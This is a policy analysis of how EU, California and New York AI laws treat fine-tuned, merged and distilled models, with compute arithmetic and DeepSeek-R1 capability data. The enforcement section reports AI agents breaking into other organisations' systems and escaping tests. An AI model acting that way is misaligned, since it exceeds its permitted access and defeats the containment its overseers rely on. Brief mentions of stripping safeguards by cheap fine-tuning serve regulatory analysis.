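Suppose that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total training compute is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, with no additional compute for post-training. A company in the EU trains it on 2 trillion more tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and roughly $1 million in rented compute, and sells the resulting model. The total is now about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

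Under the draft, the company would have acquired the safety duties. Under the final guidelines, it is not normally a provider, because it has added only 6 per cent, far less than the required third. DeepSeek does not acquire the duties either, because the Commission counts later development as part of the same model only if the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does it. Nobody therefore has to assess the modified model, even though it is over the threshold.

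If the company had added 12 trillion tokens instead, it would have used about 36 per cent of the original compute and become a provider. An annex to the guidelines requires a developer that builds on existing weights to include the compute behind them in the cumulative total. The company's model would therefore count as having used about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and fall in the higher class, even though the company itself used only 3.5 × 10^24. The Commission classifies a model by its original and new compute combined, but considers only the new compute when deciding whether the modifier is a provider.

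The one-third figure is indicative, so the Commission could still find that the smaller modification significantly altered the model's systemic risk. It could also try to designate the model, although it would then have to decide whose model it was. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. But a company that had stayed well under a published figure would have a strong defence.

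The gap is also less worrying because six per cent more general training is unlikely to make a model much more dangerous, and nobody had to assess the original either. The main weakness is the 10^25 threshold itself. Providers may also report estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so the true figure behind a reported 9.7 × 10^24 could be anywhere from about 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25.

Whether Cursor's Composer 2 meets the one-third rule depends on how its compute was split between Kimi K2.5's original training and the later training. If the original training used a quarter of the total, the later training used three times as much as the original, and whoever put the result on the EU market would be a provider in the higher class. If the original training used three quarters, the later training used exactly a third as much, which doesn't meet the threshold because the rule requires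 more than a third.

### Five modifiers in a row

Suppose five unrelated companies each train Kimi K2.5 further, and each adds 30 per cent to the total compute of the model it receives.

| Stage | Compute added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1 |
| First modifier | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| Second modifier | 2.3 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.69 |
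| Third modifier | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.27 × 10^25 | 2.2 |
| Fourth modifier | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.66 × 10^25 | 2.86 |
| Fifth modifier | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.15 × 10^25 | 3.71 |

The final total is 1.3^5, or about 3.7 times the original compute, and it passes 10^25 FLOP at the third step. Together the five have added 2.7 times the original amount, which is about eight times the one-third limit. A single company that added this much at once would have exceeded the limit, but none of the five has, because the guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications by different people.

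The result depends on what "original model" means. In the table, it means the model each company received, which fits the Act's statement that people may modify models "into new models". If the term always meant Kimi K2.5, the limit would stay at 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the second company would exceed it. But all five companies could stay under that limit by each adding 30 per cent of Kimi K2.5's own compute, and the total would still reach 2.5 times the original, or about 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP.

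In some chains like this, the fallback figures would make a modifier a provider. None of the five companies is a provider, so none has to document its compute, and a later one may be unable to find out or estimate the running total. The fourth and fifth modifiers each add more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the higher of the two fallback figures. Either would become a provider if it had to use those figures, but not if it had full records from its predecessors.

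One company could not safely split a large training run into five stages and rely on this argument. The guidelines do not mention the tactic, but the Commission would very probably treat the stages as a single modification. A chain of five independent companies is harder to deal with, and the companies may not be trying to avoid anything. Such a chain is unlikely for now because it would need about $26 million of computing at the same rental price.

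Model merging takes much less compute. It blends the weights of two or more models into one, with little or no further training. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the merged weights. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce one of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the person who merged them would have used almost no compute, far less than a third of what it took to train either model.

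The rule for distillation is more generous. To find out whether a student model is in the higher class, its developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher model. The developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, including any it discards, unless the outputs are publicly accessible. For DeepSeek's Llama-based student model, the compute used to train Llama would count, but not the compute used to train R1. The student would stay below 10^25 unless generating the training examples took an enormous amount of compute.

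### What stays with the original developer

The one-third rule also affects the original developer. The European Commission justifies it partly by saying that the first provider of a model in the higher class cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider can be expected to foresee at least some smaller changes. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports this reading, because it includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that can spread through everyone who builds on the model. A developer that publishes weights can easily foresee that somebody will fine-tune them or remove the safeguards.

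The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to use safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release the model. A filter on a company's own servers may be adequate for a closed model, but it does not protect one that people run on their own computers. The code allows open-weight release if the signatory shows that the remaining risk is acceptable given what people can do with the weights.

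Other commitments are hard to carry out after an open release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that signatories have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to introduce new safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. The developer of an open-weight model can reassess the risks and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it. The developer therefore has to do most of its useful work on foreseeable modification before release.

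According to PPC Land, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta, the original developer of Llama, announced that it would not. Meta has the same legal duties as a signatory but must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission has warned that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information, including about modifications made during a model's life.

The developer of an open-weight model in the lower class has no such duty to assess how others might modify it, and a modifier who adds less than a third of the original training compute does not have to assess the result. Most recent open-weight models are in the lower class if Epoch AI's estimates are right and the Commission has not designated them.

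### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's powers: it can demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A misleading answer to a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

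According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August. Those with models in the higher class received additional questions about their safety duties. The office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on somebody else's model. This last channel could help modifiers, who depend on the original developer for the compute figure in the one-third test.

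The best-known cases so far do not involve modified models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. No fine had been reported by early December.

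The agents in those investigations escaped from tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model before its developer puts it on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market. If the courts interpret that moment narrowly, private modifiers will be even further from the Commission's reach than they are now.

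Recall is also a weaker power over open-weight models, because it cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. Finding modified versions would take staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That covers Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2 and Nemotron-4 340B. Someone who modified one of these models using more than a third of its original training compute, and released the result today, would presumably have to comply at once, before the original developer had to.

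The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but not the duties for model providers. The Commission can change the one-third rule without another amendment, because the rule appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise or withdraw itself. It can also adjust the 10^25 threshold, or add capability tests to it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

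## California and New York: whose computing power is counted

The European Union's guidelines make a modifier responsible for a model once the added compute exceeds a set share of the compute used to train the original. About a year before the Commission published them, California's legislature passed a bill that used a fixed figure instead, but the governor vetoed it. The law California later adopted counts compute added after the original training towards a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and New York has copied the wording. Neither law makes clear whether a company that modifies somebody else's model must count the compute used to train the original.

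### SB 1047 and the copies of a covered model

Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have regulated "covered models". Under its final text, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The fine-tuner then became its developer, with the same duties as a company that had trained a covered model from scratch. From 2027 a state agency could have reset both compute figures every year.

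The compute figures would have mattered more than the dollar figures. At the European example's rate of $3 an hour for an H100 chip running at half speed, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $51 million and 10^26 about $170 million, so anyone who reached either compute figure would also have met the cost test. Because the dollar figures rose only with inflation, cheaper chips could eventually have made them matter more.

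A modified model that fell short of the fine-tuning threshold was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to it.

| What someone does to a covered model | Legal status of the result | Whose duties cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged | Derivative | Original developer's |
| Removes its safeguards without further training | Derivative | Original developer's |
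| Combines it with other software | Derivative | Original developer's |
| Fine-tunes it with 10^25 FLOP, for about $17 million | Derivative | Original developer's |
| Fine-tunes it for $5,000 | Unclear | Probably the original developer's |
| Fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, for about $68 million | New covered model | Fine-tuner's |

The $5,000 case is unclear because of an apparent drafting mistake. The bill defined a fine-tuned derivative as a model whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition left out nearly all fine-tuning, including the cheap jobs that remove a model's safeguards. A court might have corrected the mistake by reading the rest of the bill, which required developers to test for the risks of later modifications without mentioning the modifications' cost.

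Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol and explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the possibility that somebody would use the model to create another dangerous one. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to include safeguards that would stop the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. If an unreasonable risk remained that a derivative would cause a critical harm, the developer could not release the model.

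None of the shotgun laws holds a manufacturer responsible for a customer's later changes in this way. A developer could not have used its licence to avoid liability, because the bill voided any term that shifted liability to users in return for access. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a $170 million training run, the maximum would have been $17 million for a first violation and $51 million for a repeat.

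Open-source developers objected that nobody can supervise weights that strangers have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that a developer cannot predict every use of its model, and that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that someone might later have to switch off. The Future of Privacy Forum records similar criticism that the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source work.

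The final text largely answered the point about shutdown. It required a developer to be able to stop only its own training and the models and derivatives it controlled, which would not include a copy on someone else's computer. The duty to report safety incidents had the same limit.

The objection to the duty of care was stronger, because that duty had no such limit. The original developer had to consider every modification up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although it could not see or stop them. It had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety, and a court would have compared its precautions with those of its competitors. But if a model was capable enough to enable a critical harm, and anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards, its developer would have found it very hard to justify publishing the weights. Few developers would have been affected, since no open-weight model with an Epoch AI compute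 estimate had reached 10^26 FLOP by late 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies especially to modified models, because fine-tuning can specialise a model with very little compute.

### What SB 53 counts

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. It drops the earlier bill's pre-training duties, annual audits and shutdown requirement, and has no category for derivative models.

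SB 53 applies to frontier models, which the definitions reproduced by CounselStack describe as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for outputs that score well), and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

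The clause is easy to apply to a single company. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for post-training has made a frontier model, even if it treats the two as separate projects. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide to the two states' laws, points out that later training can push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not.

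### Two companies and one model

Suppose instead that Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. Company B, which is unconnected to A, spends about $34 million training it with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the result. The model's training compute now totals 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself.

The law imposes its duties on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, "at least as much computing power" as the threshold specifies. Company A does not qualify unless it intended to train the model past 10^26 FLOP itself. Whether Company B qualifies depends on how a court combines this definition with the counting clause.

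| How a court could count | Is B's version a frontier model? | Is B a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's compute counts, for both the model and the developer | Yes, at 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Everyone's compute counts for the model, but only B's own counts for B | Yes, at 1.1 × 10^26 | No |
| Only compute used by the same company counts | No, at 2 × 10^25 | No |

The main argument for counting everyone's compute is that a model is no less risky because two companies shared the training. The clause allows this reading because it refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring the developer to have made that model. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered, which suggests that the firm sees a real risk that they are.

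But counting everyone's compute leads to an absurd result when the original model is already above the threshold. If Company A had used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a student who fine-tuned its model for $50 would have trained a frontier model, because the total compute would exceed 10^26 FLOP, and would therefore be a frontier developer. Unlike SB 1047, the law sets no minimum for added compute that would prevent this.

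The definition of a frontier developer also refers to computing power that "the person has used". If other people's compute counted, those words would add almost nothing to the requirement that the person has trained a frontier model. Justice Souter made the same kind of argument about "making" in *Thompson/Center*. A court should probably count only Company B's own compute when deciding whether B is a frontier developer. The counting clause would still have a purpose, because it would stop a developer from leaving its own post-training out of the total.

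On that reading, however, nobody is the frontier developer of a model over the threshold. The law would apply to a modifier only if the modifier itself used more than 10^26 FLOP, or about $170 million of computing. That is more than ten times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

European law would not apply to Company B either, because it added only 22 per cent of the original compute, below the one-third cut-off. But Company A's model would already be far above the European threshold, so Company A would have had to assess it for systemic risk, whereas California law would not require either company to assess anything.

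Counting everyone's compute would also create a practical problem, because Company B would need to know how much compute Company A had used, and SB 53 does not require a developer below the threshold to publish that figure. Unlike the European guidelines, the Californian definitions provide no fallback figures for a modifier in this position. An outside estimate might be too rough to show whether the total exceeds the threshold.

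A company might also try to exploit the narrower reading by dividing one training run between two subsidiaries. California's definitions combine the revenues of affiliated companies but do not mention combining their compute. New York's version guards against this better because it defines a "person" to include a group of people or companies acting in concert. That would cover two subsidiaries following one plan, but not Companies A and B, which have never spoken to each other.

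### The $500 million test

Even if Company B is a frontier developer, most of the demanding duties apply only if it is "large", meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same test.

| Duty in California and New York | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
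| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from its internal use of models | No | Yes |

Suppose a court counts everyone's compute and Company B had revenue of $300 million last year. B must publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, but it does not have to find out whether its training gave the model a dangerous capability. If its revenue had been $600 million, it would need a framework explaining how it identifies and addresses dangerous capabilities.

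The test measures sales, so a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little stays below the threshold. This is reasonable if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork, but sales are a poor guide to risk. A model's abilities do not depend on its developer's revenue, and in this example Company B has already spent $34 million on computing.

The penalties are also much lower than those in SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, about 3 per cent of what Company B spent on compute.

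### Reports on modified models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer. Developers often publish a summary of a model, called a model card, which satisfies the requirement if it contains all this information.

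Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. The original developer of an open-weight frontier model must therefore report on the version it releases and on any substantially modified version it publishes later. It has no duty to report on versions that others make and release.

Anyone who modifies a model has to report only if they are a frontier developer. Because the duty refers to "an existing frontier model" and not to the developer's own, it could oddly treat two companies that make the same change differently. Suppose a company that already trains its own frontier models fine-tunes another developer's open-weight frontier model and publishes the result. It would apparently have to report on any substantial change, however little compute the change took. A start-up that did the same work would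 not have to report if only its own compute counted.

Neither state defines what makes a modification substantial. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide, so each chooses its own test. A sensible test would be based on whether the change affects what the model can do or what it refuses to do. Neither law requires this, and a developer could choose a test based on compute that fails to detect either kind of change.

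The laws deal with modification more indirectly, through their definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, including its deployment, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does something the laws specify, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A copy without its safeguards is still a frontier model, so a large developer that publishes weights should consider safeguard removal when it assesses the risk. The laws then require the developer to follow its own framework and publish a summary, but they do not forbid the release if the risk is high.

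Incident reporting covers modified models unevenly. One kind of reportable incident is an unauthorised modification of the weights that results in death or injury. If an open licence permits modification, a harmful change to a downloaded copy may count as authorised. The developer might still have to report the outcome as harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if the harm was large enough.

### New York's RAISE Act and distillation

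New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, covered frontier models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also treated a model distilled from one of these as a frontier model if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The Act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

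The distillation clause was meant to stop developers from moving a powerful model's abilities into one below the compute threshold. At the rental price above, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could have covered a student model trained with about 3 per cent of the compute at which its teacher would be covered.

The clause covered much less than it appeared to, however. The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a student model costing $6 million would not have qualified. The clause would mainly have stopped the biggest developers from releasing small copies of their own models without safety measures. It would also not have covered DeepSeek's Llama-based student, because DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A student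 that learned only one dangerous skill might not have had capabilities "similar or equivalent" to those of its teacher.

The amendments removed the clause. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model by compute alone and repeats California's counting clause almost word for word. It does not mention distillation or the compute used to train a teacher model. The Act appears not to apply to a student model whose own training takes less than 10^26 FLOP, however capable the model is. The example of Companies A and B has the same three possible answers in New York as in California.

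Lawmakers removed several other provisions about modification. The original Act required large developers to describe how they tested whether people could modify a model, or use it to create another, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The original Act also covered harm caused by another person. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm, for example with an alternative design. This rule resembles the reasoning behind California's law on convertible pistols. The final Act has no equivalent, although it allows a large developer to argue that somebody else was responsible.

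The amended Act's section on reporting also omits a protection for original developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo that Hochul issued when she signed the original Act. The memo described an agreement that would let a developer explain the limits of what it knew when reporting an incident involving a model modified by "an unaffiliated third party". The memo still shows that the governor expected original developers to report some incidents involving other people's modifications.

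New York is stricter than California in some respects. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the clause that sets these penalties covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish its report would not face them.

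New York may also be able to clarify sooner than California how its law treats companies that modify models. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act. The office could not change the definition of a frontier developer, but it could explain how it interprets the counting clause. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Davis Wright Tremaine's later guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, but its list does not mention companies that retrain those models.

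### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

The federal government briefly had its own rule on model weights. In January 2025, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to export to most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Published weights were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, which meant the rule would have covered fewer models as open ones improved. Someone who altered an open model and published the result would have been exempt, but someone who kept the new weights private could not have used the exemption for published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

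Since then, the federal debate has mainly been about whether states should regulate AI developers at all. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws still apply unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them.

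Members of Congress made several attempts to override state AI laws in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would instead have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

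Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards, with duties that depend on the developer's size. It would bring back independent audits, which California had dropped after the veto and New York had removed from its original Act. A Senate draft in September went further, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models.

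None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and SB 53 was still in force. California has also continued to act against developers. Its Attorney General's Office announced on 15 November that it was suing OpenAI (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

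The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections makes a federal standard more likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, but thinks the elections could lead to a national standard and tougher oversight. The new Congress meets in January 2027, just after the RAISE Act takes effect. If Congress adopts California's definitions, as New York did, it will also have to decide whether Company B must count Company A's compute.

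## How much capability a small amount of extra training can add

The European, Californian and New York laws mostly do not regulate those who modify a model using little compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can add almost a third of a model's original training compute without becoming a provider. Such a rule makes sense if a little extra training changes a model only a little. Experiments since 2023 suggest that this is roughly true of general ability but often false of particular skills.

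### Measuring improvement in compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Some involve fine-tuning, for example to teach the model to use a web browser. Others only change how people use the model, for example by asking it to reason step by step.

It is hard to compare such techniques because a gain of five points on a maths test may mean more, or less, than five points on a translation test. The review therefore converts each gain into extra training compute. Take a model that needed compute C to train, apply the technique, and measure the new score. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

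compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, one experiment tested two sizes of GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. The smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the one most likely to be right. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold. Fine-tuning the copy took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute.

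| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
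| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of the European threshold. With a technique that had a gain of 5, it would perform as well on the task in question as a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If the technique needed 1 per cent more training compute, the recorded total would rise only to 2.02 × 10^24 FLOP.

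These figures are rough, and some are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. The ratio also becomes enormous on any test where extra pre-training barely helps. On one maths test, a fitted trend line gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues call some of the estimates from this method implausibly high. Multiplying the gains of several techniques would probably overstate their combined effect, because each new technique is likely to add less than the last.

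The review still identified the weakness in compute thresholds, which is that a regulator watching only large training runs will miss cheap improvements that far more people can afford to make. Davidson and colleagues also advised testers to treat any measured dangerous capability as a lower bound and to leave a safety margin, since someone may later find a better way to improve the model.

### The compute in one ordinary fine-tune

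Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, or something like 75 million words. The formula for training compute gives

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama models of this size took at least 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the fine-tune adds about 0.0006 per cent. The company could repeat it about 55,000 times before reaching a third of the original compute. At the speed in the Commission's example, the fine-tune takes about 24 chip-hours and costs around $70.

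Training a model on 100 million tokens takes the same number of FLOPs whether the tokens are customer-service transcripts or worked solutions from a much stronger model, but the worked solutions can change the model far more.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful case because its developer published both the model's scores and the cost of training it. DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had finished pre-training but had not yet learned to follow instructions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained this model by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check.

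For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program gave each one a reward, r, mainly for a correct final answer, and then compared it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 solutions were correct and a correct one earned 1 point, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct solution would have an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusted the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its solutions grew longer over 10,400 rounds, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

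The result was a model called R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. To produce R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, this time combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning to make the answers readable and improve the writing.

DeepSeek puts the work on R1-Zero and R1 together at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at its assumed rental price. If the chips ran at the speed in the Commission's example, that is about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate is probably high, since chips usually run less efficiently while a model is generating text. Pre-training had taken

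6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

so the work on both models came to about 8 per cent of that. If an unrelated company had done the same to DeepSeek's published base model, it would have stayed far below the European one-third limit.

The jump from 15.6 per cent overstates what reinforcement learning added, because a base model is not yet good at answering questions. A fairer comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base.

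| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, English) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts, Chinese) | 68.0 | 63.7 |

R1 improved most in mathematics and contest programming, where DeepSeek could check answers automatically and trained heavily. It improved much less on software repairs, which DeepSeek attributes to doing little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Its knowledge of obscure facts changed only slightly, and it got worse in Chinese.

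### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek used its results to train six smaller open-weight models, four from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family and two from the Llama family. It first collected problems and had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each. It discarded wrong or unreadable solutions, which left about 600,000 examples of worked reasoning. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

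Each student then trained on these texts by predicting the next token, much as in pre-training. A student therefore learned from every step of a solution, whereas reinforcement learning had given R1 only a reward at the end. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students.

The set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Each student model trained on the full set two or three times. The table gives the compute for three passes.

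| Model | Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^20 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 5.4 × 10^20 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 6.2 × 10^20 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
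| Llama student, 70 billion | 5.4 × 10^21 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek reports that the students beat the original instruction-following versions of the same models, but it compares their scores with those of other models and gives no scores from before distillation. The closest substitute is the score of Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an earlier relative of the 7-billion-parameter student, which got 7.9 per cent on the same AIME. The student got 55.5 per cent, a gap so large that distillation very probably explains most of it, although the newer base model must have helped.

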